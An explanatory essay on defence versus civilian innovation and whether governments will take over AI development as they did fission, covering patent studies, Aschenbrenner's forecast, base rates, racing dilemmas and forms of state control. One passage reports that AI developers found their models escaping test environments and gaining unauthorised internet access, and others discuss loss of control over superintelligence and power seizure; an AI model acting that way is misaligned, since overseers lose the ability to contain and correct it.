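Crowding in and crowding out can also happen together. Moretti and colleagues found that research jobs increased much more than researchers' wages, and suggested that people may have moved in from other industries or countries, which would then have lost them. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) finds some sign of such a loss. When military spending rose, patents in general increased but green innovation suffered. The estimates are noisy, and among NATO countries innovation as a whole may have fallen.

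### What patents can and cannot show

A patent cites the earlier inventions it builds on, so economists use these citations to trace how knowledge moves. Acosta and colleagues used them to compare spin-off with spin-on among the largest defence firms. Civilian patents made 11.1% of the firms' citations to patents with a military component, while military patents made only 0.16% of their citations to civilian patents. Acosta and colleagues conclude that spin-off is much more intense than spin-on.

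That comparison is misleading because the two percentages have very different bases. The firms cited civilian patents 232,561 times and patents with a military component only 6,638 times. Civilian patents cited military work 738 times, and military patents cited civilian work 375 times. But the firms held about forty times as many civilian patents as military ones, so per patent, the military ones cited civilian work about twenty times as often as the civilian ones cited military work. On that measure spin-on looks stronger, though there were few citations in either direction.

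*Dual use inventions* (Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues, 2022) found much more spin-off by defining military inventions more broadly. It included patents in weapons categories, patents that used military terms, and all patents from companies that earned at least half their revenue from arms. Later civilian patents cited 42% of these 63,615 inventions, which were filed between 2002 and 2012. For example, an Amazon drone patent cites work by Lockheed and Northrop Grumman.

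The share of military inventions cited by civilian patents was 64% in electrical engineering but 26% in the category that includes weapons and ammunition. It also varied by country, from 65% for inventions first filed in the United States to 5% for those first filed in Russia. Caviggioli and colleagues point to the Soviet tradition of keeping military and civilian research apart. Patent rules probably also explain some of the gap, since American applicants must legally disclose relevant earlier work and so tend to cite more of it.

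Schmid tested whether military inventions spread less than civilian ones, as *Beyond Spinoff* implies. He counted how often later patents cited each of 17,735 inventions, 2,112 of them military, from 35 organisations that filed many military patents between 2006 and 2010. After he allowed for differences such as an invention's breadth and the number of countries where it was protected, the military inventions received about 3% fewer citations, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

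Schmid's result is evidence against the view that barriers around the defence industry trap its inventions. It is weaker evidence of spin-off, because he also counted citations from other military patents and from the inventor's own company. The civilian inventions he used for comparison came from the same organisations, mostly defence contractors, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out most of the civilian economy. He also warns that he did not measure what each patent cost to produce. Patents with equal citations may therefore differ in value for money.

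The most important omission from all these studies is secret work. GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography first but left no public patent, while Stanford and MIT patented their versions, so anyone counting patent citations would credit only the civilians. Companies keep secrets too, and Caviggioli and colleagues say they have no evidence on how much the defence sector differs. Patent citations also don't measure the effects of purchases. Orders in the early 1960s helped chip makers cut their prices, and may have done more for civilian computing than any military invention of the decade, but they produced no citations.

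### The Pentagon's smaller share

Defence research now makes up a much smaller share of the world's research spending. American defence research alone fell from 36% of the world total in 1960 to about 4% in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service. Over the same period, all American research, public and private, fell from 69% of the world total to 28%.

The often-quoted figure of 69% for the American share of world research spending is uncertain. Countries had no common definition of research spending until 1963, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued its first manual on the subject. Outsiders also had to guess at Soviet spending, because much of it was secret and the rouble had no market exchange rate. Any Soviet research they missed would make the American share look too large. The 36% for American defence research depends on the same world total. If the true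 American share was 50%, defence research would have been about 26% of the world total, which would still leave a steep fall.

The Pentagon's share fell mainly because others spent more. Moretti and colleagues report that the federal government still spent $78.1 billion on defence research in 2016, 57% of its total research funding. Defence research fell from over 0.8% of American GDP in the late 1980s to 0.45% in 2001, then recovered to 0.59% by 2008. But foreign governments and companies everywhere also increased their research, and the Pentagon had no control over most of it.

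A world total can also hide differences between fields. An agency that provides 4% of the world's research funding may still dominate hypersonic missiles, where it is almost the only customer, but in AI it has to compete with companies that outspend it many times over.

### Which explanations survive

Five factors that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, and the table covers only six cases. In the American bomb project, nearly every factor favored military leadership. The project needed enormous plants, its materials were easy to guard, it had no civilian market, the country was at war, and a trusted adviser asked for the Army. We can't tell from this case alone which of these factors mattered.

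Pairs of cases are more useful. Radar and fission were developed during the same war and under the same government, and Vannevar Bush advocated for both, so neither war nor a trusted advocate can explain why only one of them went to the Army. They differed in whether the work needed new kinds of factory, whether an industry already existed and how many military services wanted the product. Another pair, GCHQ and the American universities, is good evidence that a state cannot keep control of something others can discover cheaply.

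Cost helps explain who leads, but only in a narrow sense. The Army took over when a project needed plants that no company would build at its own risk, and a large total bill alone was not enough. Easy copying limits anyone's control over a technology, including a company's. The civilian market helps explain who leads once a technology is mature. War and trusted advocates help explain when governments commit money, but they do not reliably predict who will direct the work.

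Cost and the civilian market are the hardest factors to separate, because a large market lets companies pay for expensive development. AI is the only one of the six cases in which private companies have paid for development on the scale of the bomb project, and they lead it, which suggests that the market matters more than the cost. But those companies grew up without a world war, so the comparison with fission cannot show how much of their lead comes from the civilian market and how much from the absence of an emergency like that of 1942.

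## Will governments take over AI as they took over fission?

In his 2024 essay *The Project*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work people can do. He used the Manhattan Project as his model. The US Army took charge of fission less than four years after its discovery, but no armed force has taken charge of AI in the seventy years since the field was named.

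Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction. He also thinks a government project would be the least bad option, but that view needs a separate argument, since a takeover could be likely and still be a mistake.

### The argument for a government project

His argument has six steps:

1. Companies will keep multiplying the money and computing power behind each new model, and researchers will find more efficient methods. By 2027 or 2028, models trained on $100 billion computing clusters will do the work of remote employees.
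2. AI systems will then take over AI research and make a decade's progress in about a year. This will produce superintelligence, AI much smarter than any person.
3. Superintelligence will decide wars. A lead of months could be enough, and the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
4. Start-ups cannot protect, command or safely manage such a system.
5. Officials will notice late and then act fast, as they did in March 2020, when the country shut down for Covid within weeks and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP.
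6. The government will therefore take charge, in one legal form or another.

A technology can decide wars without the government building it, so the case for a government takeover of AI depends largely on what start-ups cannot do. Aschenbrenner gives three reasons for a takeover. A trained model is a file that a spy can copy, and he thinks only the intelligence agencies could protect it from an all-out Chinese effort to steal it. A chief executive with a superintelligence could overthrow the government, whereas courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the army for centuries. And competing companies may not slow down when they see warning signs.

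He allows for literal nationalisation but does not expect it, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed do, or "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the government. He points out that no private company may possess a complete nuclear weapon, so his project would be unusually private by comparison. Once the danger had passed, companies would return to civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology for the 707 airliner. Such an arrangement would count as a takeover only if officials chose what to train, but he expects the government to be "at the helm".

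### His dates so far

Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. In early December 2026 that period had barely begun, so the absence of a project does not yet prove him wrong. His prediction that AI would earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026 is easier to check. The industry as a whole has plausibly reached that figure, since Anthropic's revenue alone was running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026.

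Automation of AI research is harder to judge. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on the AI industry, thought in November that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued (Zvi, in *AI #195*).

Aschenbrenner also expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI system hacking critical systems on its own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have since reported that their models got out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* article, describes alarm in Washington but argues that AI has not had a moment like the bombing of Hiroshima that turns fear into political action. However, governments do not always wait for a disaster before they act. The Army took over fission three years before Hiroshima, based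 on a calculation and the word of a trusted adviser.

He thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside AI companies was a fairly likely trigger. The nearest event so far concerned the chipmaker Nvidia (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). According to an October report in the New York Times, US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a major Nvidia customer, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Members of Congress responded with investigations and proposals for stricter controls on chip exports. Nvidia's chief executive resigned, and Trump pressed the board to reinstate him. Nvidia does not train the leading models, so this is an imperfect test, but the government showed no sign of wanting to run the company.

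The political mood is closer to what he predicted. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Lau and colleagues describe a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to which its sponsor was adding audits of AI systems that help build their successors. A group of business leaders wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. These proposals would restrict the companies but leave them in charge of their research.

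### Why electricity had no Manhattan Project

One reply to Aschenbrenner, published a month after his essay, accepts his premises about scaling and military value but denies that they imply a government project. It compares AI to electricity, which also spread quickly, gave great power to those who had it, and is needed for every tank and missile. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing. Governments bought all of these, often without being the largest customer, and private companies kept most of the production.

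The reply's explanation is that a military can keep the last few steps secret and leave the rest open. An air force protects a stealth bomber's blueprints but doesn't need to hide how a power station works. If AI is similar, an army can buy a general model and add its own secret data, tools and plans.

The disagreement is therefore about how much work it takes to turn a general model into a military capability. In 2024 it seemed to take a lot. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real software repairs, while a start-up's system that added tools and instructions to a language model solved 14% to 23%. A reader objected that such additions are cheap, since a few engineers can build them in months. Training the model is the expensive part, and a thief who copied the model would avoid that cost.

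Events since then support both sides. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies in May 2026 resemble ordinary purchases. But the government briefly restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5, which could already exploit weaknesses in software and so needed much less work to become a weapon. Officials may treat most AI like electricity but restrict a few capabilities as they restrict munitions.

Steel also has a more complicated history than the reply suggests. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him that June because Congress had not given him the power. The industry stayed private partly because its owners won in court.

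High training costs lead to fewer AI projects but do not guarantee a single one either, according to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose a leading model costs $100 billion to train and the market is worth $250 billion. Two companies that split the market would each receive $125 billion and cover their costs, while three would each receive about $83 billion and lose money. Competition would probably lower prices and shrink total revenue, so the gap between revenue and training costs would have to be wider than in this example.

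### What 27.5 technologies suggest

A base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which something happened, is a rough starting point for a forecast. Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of 27.5 important innovations made between 1886 and 2023, including general-purpose technologies, ambitious goals of scientific fields, and major dual-use technologies. A later study used the list to estimate how often the US government had control, meaning that it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the first success. This definition can include joint ventures but excludes ordinary regulation.

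| Group | Innovations | Under US government control | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During a world war or the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Lower cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Shared control accounts for the fractions in the third column. A high-cost innovation is one that would cost more than $1 billion today if it took the same share of GDP.

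The study combines the war rate (35%) and the peace rate (19%) in two scenarios, using a forecasting site's estimate of a 56% chance that AGI would arrive within ten years. In the first scenario, the United States and China spend those ten years in a cold war, and 70% of later years are peaceful. The rate for the later years is 0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 35%, or about 24%, so the overall rate is 0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × 24%, or about 30%. In the second scenario, those ten years are peaceful, as are 80% of later years, and the overall rate is about 20%.

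AI is expensive, so the author also suggested counting each high-cost innovation three times. The eight cases become 24, and the three under government control become nine:

(3 × 3 + 4.7) / (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 / 43.5 ≈ 31%

Relabeling one high-cost case changes the estimate more than counting those cases three times did. If one more of the eight had been under government control, the numerator would be 16.7 and the estimate 38%. If one fewer had been, the numerator would be 10.7 and the estimate 25%. There would then be little reason to count the high-cost cases three times, because two of the eight, or 25%, would have been under government control, almost the same as the 24% for cheaper innovations.

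Such changes are easy to imagine. The list records no government control over the aeroplane, because the Wright brothers worked independently, although the armed forces later had great influence over aircraft makers. It also records none over decoding the human genome, but one critic objected that the government had started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. The critic added that if control is judged by who first invented a technology, AI is already private, because academics devised neural networks with little government involvement. The author accepted that the labels were approximate.

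The author acknowledges other limits. The sample is small, the cost estimates were quick, and the list omits important technologies such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The division between war and peace mostly separates 1914–1991 from all other years, so something else about that period could explain the difference. Chance could also explain it. If the cases were independent, the standard error, a measure of how much a gap varies by chance, would be about 17 percentage points for the gap between war and peace and 20 for the gap between the two cost groups. Each observed gap is smaller than its standard error.

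The study found no clear fall in government control over time. It also traced a doubtful claim, that the United States accounted for 69% of world research in 1960, to a diagram that apparently covered only the G7 countries. The study's own estimate of the American share, based on seven of the ten largest economies, fell from 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020.

The main difficulty in applying the list to AI is that it includes both technologies the government started and technologies it took over. Companies already direct frontier AI research, so the government would have to take it from them. Even fission research was already government-funded when the Army took it over. A takeover of AI would therefore be unusual, though these rates are far too high to rule one out.

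### Where the Manhattan comparison fails

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (c. 2019), Joseph Martin and Marta Halina listed five conditions that helped the bomb project and were missing from AI. The bomb's makers started with settled physics and a clearly defined problem. They had a rare concentration of experts, many of them refugees, and enormous funding for one project. They also feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

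The argument about money has weakened. Martin and Halina put the bomb's cost at about $30 billion in modern money and thought worldwide AI investment might reach that amount over several decades. Four companies planned capital spending of 24 times the bomb's cost for 2026 alone, though not all of it was for AI and the companies were competing with one another. The argument about science has weakened too. Companies have greatly improved their models even though researchers still do not understand the principles of intelligence. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes a race that relies on known mathematics and model designs, where progress comes from refining them and getting chips.

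The lack of a clear goal is still a good objection. Everyone at the Trinity test in July 1945 could see that the bomb worked, but researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. A government would find it hard to organise a crash programme without knowing when the programme had finished.

Martin and Halina also say the government could conscript almost all the relevant experts. That overstates the government's power over the physicists, many of whom would not have joined Los Alamos as soldiers. AI researchers would have similar bargaining power if the government asked them to work at a secure site.

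For the historian Adam Tooze, the main difference between AI and the Manhattan Project is who pays. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he describes an AI industry driven by private fortunes, risky debt and financial engineering, and repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping AI might crash it, which gives the government a reason to leave the companies alone while they prosper, but also a reason to step in if they fail.

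Refugee scientists spent two years trying to interest the US government in an atomic bomb. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* therefore exaggerates when it calls the bomb project and AI development polar opposites on the grounds that the government initiated and oversaw the whole bomb project. Fission and AI look more alike at the start than they do once large sums were needed. The government paid for the uranium plants, while investors and companies are paying for the data centres.

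In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) looks instead at who can make a dangerous decision alone. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving individuals so much responsibility. But it fails to capture how the harm happens. A nuclear weapon kills when a government uses it, whereas a released model does harm later, through many users whom the company does not command, so controlling the release decision is not enough for AI.

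The comparison is right in several ways. Like the bomb, AI needs huge physical sites, and CSIS recalls that the Army protected the bomb's sites with guards, staff vetting and counterintelligence. The builders also have similar motives. Roberto Tallarita went through Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to find out why physicists built something they thought could wipe out humanity, and their reasons reminded him of what AI developers say now (*Why would anyone build it?*, 2026). Martin and Halina themselves accept one similarity, that technical experts often have little influence over how governments use what they build.

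### Should the government take over?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* calls this the Commission's top recommendation. The best case for such a program relies on Aschenbrenner's reasoning that if the first country with superintelligence could disarm all the others, coming second would be intolerable. A national project could pool chips and researchers, guard them properly, and pause near the end of development without an American competitor overtaking it.

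In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen of RAND and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, call for a large national programme modelled on Apollo, which was public and civilian, rather than on the Manhattan Project. They expect AGI to be useful in many fields, so a country would gain most by spreading it through its economy. Secrecy would slow that down and make people suspicious. They blame nuclear power's association with weapons, among other things, for the public's distrust of an industry that by their count caused 11 American deaths in 70 years. A contest to build power stations and data centres would also suit China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

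By one estimate, either programme would cost about $100 billion a year today. That is far less than the big technology companies planned to spend in 2026, so spending that much would not by itself give the government control of the field.

#### One Western project or several

Forethought asks whether the United States and its allies should merge their AGI projects into one. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but competition can push companies to expose one another's faults and publish safety research. Pooled computing power could increase the American lead over China and leave more time for caution. But it could also prompt China to pool its own, and bureaucracy could slow the American project. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more attractive target.

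Merging the companies' projects would more clearly concentrate power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to notice misconduct or the incentive to sell similar services to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the president. Forethought's best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good, because a small group might use the project to seize permanent control. It stresses that this is very uncertain, and that a good version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version of the other. The case for merging would be much stronger if several companies could not be protected from Chinese theft.

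#### The danger of racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished building it. A system able to defeat a great power would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could become too powerful for democracy to restrain.

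On this view, winning the race is worse than neither side racing, which makes it a trust dilemma. Suppose a government scores the outcomes like this: 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if only the other side races. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, the average scores are:

- Holding back: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- Racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is better than racing when p, the chance that the other side also holds back, is above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would score 4 and mutual restraint 3, so racing would be better whatever the other side did. The scores are invented, but they illustrate why Katzke and Futerman emphasize inspections so strongly, since inspections could raise each side's confidence that the other is holding back.

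They expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This is the weakest part of their case, because the companies closest to building such a system in 2026 also sell AI to the public and can use the same kinds of chips for both.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. The first atomic race is another reason for caution. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2022) argues that better intelligence about Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, and that the American rush to build the bomb gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal.

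#### Public ownership and its opponents

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues for nationalisation from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives should not depend on a few very rich owners. When readers thought he wanted to bail out the companies, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he meant confiscation (Ackerman, 2026). The best version of his case is that the public should control the decisions because everyone bears the risk.

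Ackerman objects to how AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Public ownership of AI would not have to mean military control, since Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946. But the government already owned the atomic plants. To take over an AI company, it would have to pay just compensation under the Constitution, and a company with public shareholders would be expensive to buy and likely to sue.

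Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes government control. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he observes that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. The Pentagon's VHSIC chip programme and the export limits on encryption are good evidence for his side, but they show only that control can be wasteful. If a single AI system could do catastrophic harm, preventing that harm would justify some waste.

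### Control without nationalisation

A government can gain a good deal of power over AI without owning a company. The table lists the main ways, from mildest to most severe.

| Form of control | What the government gains | Precedent or proposal | Who directs the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | A say in the products it buys | The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 | Companies |
| Security rules | Power over staff, sites and publication | Clearances for nuclear weapons work | Companies, within the rules |
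| Licensing | Power to block a release or a training run | Licences for private nuclear reactors | Companies, unless officials refuse |
| Part-ownership | A share of profits and perhaps votes | Federal stakes in AI companies, discussed in 2026 | Depends on the votes |
| Emergency seizure | Temporary command | The steel mills in 1952 | Officials, if the courts allow it |
| Nationalisation | Ownership | Atomic plants after 1946 | Officials, or contractors they appoint |

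Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave. Such rules could also give the officials who grant clearances control over who works on AI. Robert Oppenheimer lost his influence over American nuclear policy when the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance in 1954, although he had never been its employee.

A licensing regulator that can only block a finished model controls its use, while one that must approve each large training run helps direct the research. Forethought suggests requiring companies to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable models, to keep them from racing. Some companies themselves want legislation. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a five-part plan for it.

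The US government could also become a part-owner of AI companies, as Deutscher reported in June 2026 in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick accused Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for giving the government stakes in private companies after calling Democrats socialists. A small stake without special voting rights would give the government little control, but a veto over particular decisions could give it much more, even with few shares.

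An emergency seizure would be the fastest way to gain control, but it might not last. Truman lost control of the steel mills within two months of seizing them. Carrying out the Pentagon's February 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic would have tested the law's limits. Even if officials seized the computers and trained models, they would still need the staff, who could resign, to build better models.

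Audits and incident reporting seem more likely next steps than a takeover, because they already have support in Congress and leave the costs with investors. A serious attack or a war could change that quickly, and a takeover would be easier if the government had already vetted the staff and inspected the sites.

### What open research would need

Open research would lead if universities and others who publish their methods built the best models, or at least worked out how to build them. Releasing a model's weights doesn't count as open research, because the company can still keep the training data and methods secret and decide not to release the next model.

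Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall a couple of years behind as training costs rose and companies stopped publishing their methods. He thought only two or three developers would remain at the frontier. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months, much shorter than he had predicted. But in December 2026 Zvi still assumed that closed American models had a large lead.

Computing power is the biggest obstacle. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the amount used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a university group with a tenth of a company's computing power would be about 1.7 years behind, since 4^1.7 is roughly 10. Better methods could shorten the delay, but companies can copy any method the group publishes. Public supercomputers would help only if their budgets grew almost as fast as the companies'.

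A government could instead make the companies share their models. Forethought proposes that the leading developer might have to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips, so it grows more than fourfold a year, and the buyers would be less than 1.7 years behind. The buyers would still depend on the leader to train the models.

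Open researchers might do better with an approach that needs less computing power. Public-key cryptography became an open field because a few academics could do the essential work with pencil and paper. Chessen and Martell want public money for alternatives to the designs that companies favour, and for shared data about how experts solve real problems. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons of the bomb project are talent and steady research funding, and that China is applying them while America risks forgetting them. If companies could use a more efficient method on far more chips, universities would not stay ahead for long unless extra computing power stopped making much difference.

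Researchers would also need to remain free to publish. Aschenbrenner opposes releasing the most advanced models because China and terrorist groups could use them. That argument gets stronger as the models become more dangerous, and researchers might censor themselves, as American physicists did in 1940.
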